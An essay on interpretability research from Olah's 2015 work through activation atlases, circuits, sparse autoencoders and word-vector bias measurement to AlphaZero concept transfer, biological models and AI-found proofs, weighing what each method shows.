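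"Activation Atlas" ran one million images through the network and kept the activation vector, often several hundred numbers long, for one random patch of each. It used UMAP to arrange the vectors on a plane, divided the plane into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell. For every average, a program repeatedly adjusted an image until it produced activations close to that average. The resulting map consists of synthetic pictures of things such as fur, water, text and fruit. These pictures are meant to show what the patches in each cell have in common, whereas viewers of Karpathy's map had to guess what neighbouring photographs shared.

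Carter and colleagues also used the atlas to come up with experiments. When they compared the activations that favour "grey whale" with those that favour "great white shark", they found that one of the shark pictures looked like the stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and gums. They pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's label changed to "great white shark". They tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the label changed to the intended class in about two out of five images. Choosing the best corner and size for each image raised this to about half.

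This is stronger evidence than the colours on the word map, because the researchers used the picture to predict an error and then caused it. But it covers only selected cases. Carter and colleagues tested one network and note that many pairs of classes don't suggest any useful patch. Patches that a computer optimizes to fool a network also work far more reliably, though they don't come from a person's understanding of the network.

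Atlases of two slightly different models can't usefully be compared, and even within one model, similar features appear in unrelated places from layer to layer. An atlas also averages activations, which hides how they combine. A network can combine a few hundred neurons in an enormous number of ways, but the atlas shows only typical combinations, each as a single image. A viewer can see that windows, a crane and water all count towards "fireboat", but not how the network computes any of them.

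### Features, circuits and universality

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for the missing computation in the weights. The essay opened the Circuits programme with three claims, which its authors called speculative:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in a layer's activation space.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these.
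- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is universality.

If $a$ is a layer's activation vector and a feature is a direction $v$, the feature's value is $v \cdot a$. When $v$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the feature is one neuron. The connection between a feature $u$ in one layer and a feature $v$ in the next is $u^\top W v$, where $W$ holds the weights between the layers. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them.

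The main example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Images optimized to activate one of these neurons contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate it most. When such a photograph is rotated, the neuron gradually stops responding and its neighbour in the family starts to respond.

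The weights show how this works. An earlier layer has simpler curve detectors, and a five-by-five grid of weights connects each of them to each full detector. When both respond to the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the full detector responds when small pieces of curve line up along the right path. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along that curve. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights by hand according to this explanation, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones. They could not rule out that the neurons occasionally respond to something else, but they concluded any such cases must be rare or weak.

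Universality had less support. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four well-known vision networks, and some low-level features in networks trained on pictures of places rather than objects. They described this evidence as anecdotal. Earlier studies had found correlated neurons and similar representations in different networks, but neurons can be correlated without detecting the same feature. For example, a dog detector in one network and a fur detector in another would have a correlation of 0.95 across 1,000 photographs, if 100 were of dogs and ten were of other furry things, yet a fur coat would activate only the fur detector.

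A high similarity score between whole representations may also reflect either shared learning or just a shared architecture, and researchers need an untrained baseline to tell which. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found an average CKA of 0.612 after training but 0.864 between models with random weights. By contrast, Kornblith and colleagues had found that similarity between image classifiers did depend on training. To establish universality, Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to find the same well-understood features in several layers of many models, and then show that similar weights connect those features.

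### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are harder to explain than the curve detectors. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits harder to interpret, because if two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The network sometimes mixes features that it had already separated. In one layer, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by their windows above and wheels below. The next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. An $n$-dimensional space can hold only $n$ perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers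 can tell which of the two is present.

If this is right, the useful directions are not the neurons, and PCA won't find them all either, since it gives at most $n$ directions. A sparse autoencoder looks for a larger set. It is a small network that turns an activation vector $a$ into a longer list of feature values $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wa + b)$ and then rebuilds the vector as $\hat a = Vf + c$. Training minimizes

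$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first part penalizes a poor copy, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Each column of $V$ is then a candidate feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton, Olah and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this method to break a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. A low penalty doesn't guarantee that the features are true explanations, so people still have to test each one, much as Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors.

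Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did such tests on a much larger model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using a tool closely related to the sparse autoencoder. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had used the state as an intermediate step. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

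### How much Circuits owes to the 2015 post

Olah's website lists the 2015 post, the atlas and Circuits under the same heading, "Visualizing Neural Networks". The atlas article cites the post, apparently for the idea that people could use a network's representations as tools, but it compares its layout with Karpathy's map. According to the notes at the end of *Zoom In*, Olah first tried to explain neurons by their weights in 2018, and all the group's work on InceptionV1 is indebted to Alex Mordvintsev's early explorations of vision models. Olah and Mordvintsev had worked together on a Google post about generating images from networks, published later in 2015. These sources therefore give more evidence that the later work shares the 2015 post's author and purpose than that its methods came directly from the post.

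Some of the 2015 outlook survived. *Zoom In* still treats a layer's activations as a vector space, and universality is a more precise form of the question Olah had asked about models with comparable results. But the object of study changed from distances between inputs to directions and the connections between them. In 2015 Olah described meta-SNE as a move from looking at trees to seeing the forest, and five years later he was proposing to spend thousands of hours on individual neurons and weights. The standard of evidence also rose, since anyone who claims to understand a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights.

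## Using a network's representations to understand data

*Visualizing Representations* (2015) dealt with both explaining networks and using them to understand data. Circuits later continued the first effort. On the second, Olah noted that people had long talked about visualizing neural networks, but that the converse idea of using networks for visualization was "almost entirely unexplored".

Olah argued that people can't think about raw data with hundreds of dimensions. A trained network turns such data into simpler representations, which an interface can present to the human senses. He concluded that learned representations are "essential to helping humans understand new forms of data".

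### Senses people don't have

Olah took the first step from a talk by the interface designer Bret Victor, who quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming's suggestion that, just as there are sounds people can't hear, there may be thoughts they can't think. Victor replied that people know about those sounds because they built tools to detect them. A microphone connected to an oscilloscope turns ultrasound into a visible line. Olah wanted tools that would do the same for data.

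Olah took human vision as his model. The eye receives messy, high-dimensional data, and the brain transforms it so well that seeing feels easy. People lack this ability for most other data. Olah asked readers to imagine a sense that took in a whole library at once and showed which parts were alike, or one that made particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider as clear as pictures. Sensors already record the collisions, but not in a form the human brain can handle.

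The word "essential" is justified only if no other method can supply that form. Olah considered two alternatives. The first is to project data straight into an existing sense, as a microscope does, but this works because small things look much like large ones. For most data, he thought, a projection such as PCA keeps about as much of the data as the average colour keeps of a photograph. The second is to summarize the data with means and variances, which he compared to "describing clouds as ovals". He did not list a machine that explains its results in words, which was a remote prospect in 2015.

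Olah compared a network to a telescope. Looking through a telescope teaches people something about the instrument, but more about the stars. A scratch on the lens stands out, and a better telescope reveals the flaws of a worse one. The comparison is weakest on this matter of spotting flaws, because astronomers understand lenses well enough to tell a scratch from a star, whereas someone looking at unfamiliar data through a network may mistake a quirk of the network for a fact about the data.

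He also admitted that nobody had optimized these representations for human brains, and that he had no idea how to do it. He claimed only that they were "much nicer than the original data". Research on chess programs supports this up to a point. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. This network did not fit Olah's observation that higher-level representations tend to be easier for people to understand.

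Translating a network's representations into another form can make them easier to interpret. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a DNA model's activations with the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from them. The features were easier to interpret in 42 of 55 tests.

### The map of Wikipedia

Olah's best example was a t-SNE map of a random sample of Wikipedia articles. The vectors behind it came from a method that Dai, Olah and Le (2015), in *Document Embedding with Paragraph Vectors*, tested on 4.49 million articles. Each article $a$ gets a vector $v_a$, each word $w$ gets a vector $u_w$, and training adjusts them so that the article's vector predicts its words. In its plainest form, the predicted probability of a word is

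$$P(w \mid a) = \frac{e^{u_w \cdot v_a}}{\sum_{w'} e^{u_{w'} \cdot v_a}}.$$

The network has to make similar predictions for articles that use similar words, so it learns similar vectors for them. Predicting a word directly requires a sum over the whole vocabulary of 915,715 words, which is slow, so Dai and colleagues arranged the words in a tree and predicted the path to each word instead.

They tested the vectors with questions that each involved three articles, the first two of them related. A method answers correctly if it puts the first article closer to the second than to the third, so guessing would score 50%. They wrote 172 questions by hand, such as whether "Deep learning" is closer to "Machine learning" than to "Computer network", and generated another 19,876 from Wikipedia's categories.

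| Method | Handmade questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph vectors | 93.0% | 78.8% |
| Weighted word counts | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| Average of the article's word vectors | 84.9% | 74% |
| LDA, which describes a text as a mixture of topics | 82% | 67.7% |

The comparison with word counts is the important one because they involve no learned representation. Olah had argued that a map drawn without a network would show only the geometry of the raw data, while a network brings out its underlying structure and sometimes "the very meaning of the data". Paragraph vectors beat word counts by seven points on the handmade questions, a difference of only about 12 questions, and by half a point on the generated ones. For each method with an adjustable vector length, Dai and colleagues also reported the length that scored best on those same questions. Word counts had no length to adjust,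 so they didn't get this advantage.

The generated questions may understate the difference, since Wikipedia's categories are a poor guide to meaning. Olah noted, for example, that every human being falls under "applied ethics". On a third test, with 20,000 questions about scientific papers, paragraph vectors scored 85.0% and word counts 80.4%. The paragraph vectors used 100 numbers per paper, while the vocabulary had almost a million words. This is good evidence that a learned representation can be far smaller than the raw data and still capture what makes documents similar. The evidence that the representation has to come from a neural network is weaker, because LDA, an older statistical method, also scored 85.0%.

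None of these scores measures what a person learns from the map. Olah was surprised that so many articles fall into a few topics such as sport, music, films and species. He asked why sport was "so massive" and answered that every athlete, team, stadium and season can have its own article. This reading depends on the size of clusters, which t-SNE does not reliably preserve. Dai and colleagues instead attributed the spread of the sports articles to the wide range of sports descriptions. The map can't show whether a region is large because it holds many articles or because its articles vary. Counting the articles in each category would settle this without a map or a network.

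His other readings are safer because they depend on which articles are neighbours, and one can check this from lists of nearest neighbours. Tennis forms its own group within sport, films from outside the West sit apart from other films, and articles on human proteins are grouped together. Most readers could have guessed most of this about Wikipedia, though. Olah offered the map as a proof of concept and was "not even sure" he thought it was "terribly useful".

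### Word directions as a social measurement

Dai and colleagues also did arithmetic with their vectors. They subtracted the word vector for "American" from the vector for the article on Lady Gaga and added the word vector for "Japanese". The nearest article to the result was about the Japanese singer Ayumi Hamasaki.

Olah used the same kind of subtraction to measure how people use language. The difference $d = v(\text{man}) - v(\text{woman})$ gives a direction, and the dot product $v(w)\cdot d$ measures how far any word $w$ lies along it. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the most masculine words by this measure were about the military, leadership and sport, and the most feminine were about reproduction, romance, healthcare and entertainment. Olah stressed that the ranking reflects how a culture uses words and would change with the texts and the model. He hoped that sociologists would find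 the method useful, especially in studies of gender, race and disability.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, checked such measurements against the US census. They averaged the vectors of several words for men into $m$ and several words for women into $f$, and scored each occupation by how much closer it was to $f$ than to $m$. With squared distances, this is almost Olah's method:

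$$\lVert v(w)-m\rVert^2 - \lVert v(w)-f\rVert^2 = 2\,v(w)\cdot(f-m) + \lVert m\rVert^2 - \lVert f\rVert^2.$$

The last two terms are the same for every word, so only the position along $f-m$ affects the ranking. Garg and colleagues used plain distances, which usually give a similar order.

In vectors trained on Google News, the proportion of women in each occupation accounted for 46% of the variation in the scores. Occupations with about as many women as men scored close to zero. Garg and colleagues found a similar relationship in vectors from other texts. They also used separate vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990, and a given score corresponded to a similar percentage of women in every decade. A score of −0.05, for instance, corresponded to about 12% women.

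Words can appear together without indicating who does a job. *Sexist textbooks* (2024), a study of gender bias in schoolbooks, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which links a male word to "doctor" without giving the doctor's gender. The study raises this problem for simple counts of words in the same sentence, but such sentences can also affect word vectors, which learn from nearby words.

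Garg and colleagues partly answer this objection by reinterpreting what the scores measure. They used online workers' ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women. When they predicted the scores from both the ratings and the census figures, the ratings still mattered but the census figures added nothing detectable. The scores therefore track stereotypes more closely than employment. This makes them a poor substitute for a census, but it suits Olah's purpose, since he wanted to measure culture. The raters may not have represented the US population, which somewhat weakens this reply. Researchers have since applied the approach widely. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) measured gender associations in Wikipedia text from 82 languages.

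This is the part of Olah's proposal that other fields could use most directly. A direction gives each word a number, which a researcher can compare with outside data without drawing a picture.

### What would count as success

Olah's readers already understood English, so his word directions are weak evidence that a network's representations can help people understand data they can't otherwise grasp. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) offer a way to judge that larger goal by distinguishing two uses of a computer. Cognitive outsourcing means handing over a problem and getting an answer, while cognitive transformation means learning new concepts or operations and thinking with them afterwards.

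Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A network trained on more than 50,000 fonts describes each character with 40 numbers instead of 4,096 pixels. Subtracting the average of some ordinary fonts from the average of some bold ones gives a "bolding vector", and adding it to another font makes that font bolder. Besides thickening the lines, it lowers the bar of a capital A to keep the enclosed space open, as professional designers do. The network learned this rule from examples, and a user could learn it by playing with the tool.

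A user could learn mistakes from a representation in the same way. Carter and Nielsen describe a "smile vector" for photographs that also made faces look more feminine, because women in the training data smiled more often than men. People can notice this error only because they already know what a smile is.

Carter and Nielsen judge such tools in the long term by whether scientists use them to reach understanding they couldn't have reached otherwise. The Wikipedia map doesn't pass this test. A stricter test, which suits an experiment better, is whether a person can do something new after they stop using the tool.

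### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this stricter test in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and selecting one. Schut and colleagues compared the activations $z_t^+$ at each step $t$ of the selected continuation with the activations $z_t^-$ of a worse one. They looked for a direction $v$ with few non-zero entries for which $v\cdot z_t^+$ was higher than $v\cdot z_t^-$ at every step. Such a direction is a candidate for a concept that is more strongly present in the better continuation.

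They then removed about 98% of the candidate concepts. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked it could learn it from examples, and if it fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They were given no descriptions of the concepts, because the method doesn't produce any.

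In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, then retreated to e3. The pawn's move weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. After studying this concept, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles, up from none of four.

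Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. All four improved, by 9 to 42 percentage points. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

These numbers are small, and the result looks less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But if the 13 concepts are the sample, changes this varied imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero. The experiment also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They did run that comparison with the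 computer student, which learned much less from random positions.

The result still supports Olah's idea, because chess players at the limit of human skill probably learned something from a network's internal vectors. But the players never saw the vectors or a map of them. The vectors were used to select related positions, and the players learned from those positions, as chess students have long done.

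### Findings from biological models

Data about genes and cells are closer to what Olah had in mind, since people have no sense for them. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. It is about Pleiades, a network with seven billion weights trained on human DNA and on methylation, the small chemical tags that help control genes. Researchers at Prima Mente, which developed Pleiades, had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood samples from 81 people.

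Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, and Goodfire expected the network to rely on that. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features and traced which ones affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the effect, and all nine correlated closely with the length of the DNA fragments.

The team then tested the idea without the network. They computed simple statistics of fragment length, selected 11 of them using the original samples, and fed these to an ordinary statistical classifier. On 25 people from a separate study, the classifier scored 0.78, while one built the same way from methylation scored 0.55. The score is the chance that a random patient ranks above a random healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5.

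With only 25 people, the 95% interval for fragment length runs from 0.56 to 0.95 and overlaps the one for methylation, 0.29 to 0.79. So the test suggests that fragment length carries a signal but can't establish that it works better than methylation. The participants were new, but the team that proposed the hypothesis also tested it. Goodfire points out that fragment length may reflect how laboratories collected the samples instead of the disease.

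Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes features in a DNA model from the Arc Institute. One feature reported for that model seemed to mark prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA* (2026), an independent benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on its own set of genomes. On average the feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on the same model. It marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others, so it is useful but less reliable than its label suggests.

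People can also learn from a network only what it has learned. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined two networks trained on the activity of genes in single cells, and found that between 29% and 59% of their features matched entries in biological databases. But when *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared predictions from the features with experiments that suppressed individual genes, the predictions gave the right direction of change only 56.4% of the time. The networks had mostly learned which genes are active together, and very little about which genes control which, so their features would mislead someone who took them for a map of causes.

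### Explanations without inspection

By late 2026, AI systems could explain a result in words or write out a proof, an alternative missing from Olah's list. People could follow either one without looking at the systems' activations.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a good example of people learning something new about mathematics from a network without inspecting it. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial takes strings of bits, returns values between 0 and 1, has low degree and isn't nearly constant, some single bit must have a substantial influence on it. One consequence is that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster at yes-or-no questions on most random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the startup's research system found a proof using a non-public Anthropic model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture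 proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that experts had already gone over the proof and understood it, and that four researchers had written an exposition for others.

People don't always understand a correct proof so quickly. After OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. He reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November came with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. People still have to turn such output into something they can think with, which is the problem Olah was writing about, but the output is now an argument they can work on without the network.

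A defender of inspection can reply that a written explanation need not show what the model relied on. This hardly matters for a proof, because readers can check each step however the model arrived at it, but a diagnosis from a blood sample has no such steps. If Pleiades had come with a written explanation based on the medical literature, it would probably have named methylation, and it would have sounded convincing. Inspecting the model's features pointed the researchers to fragment length instead, which gave them a different hypothesis to test.

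Some kinds of understanding that people can get from AI do not depend on learned representations. Inspecting them is most useful when a network predicts something well and nobody knows why.
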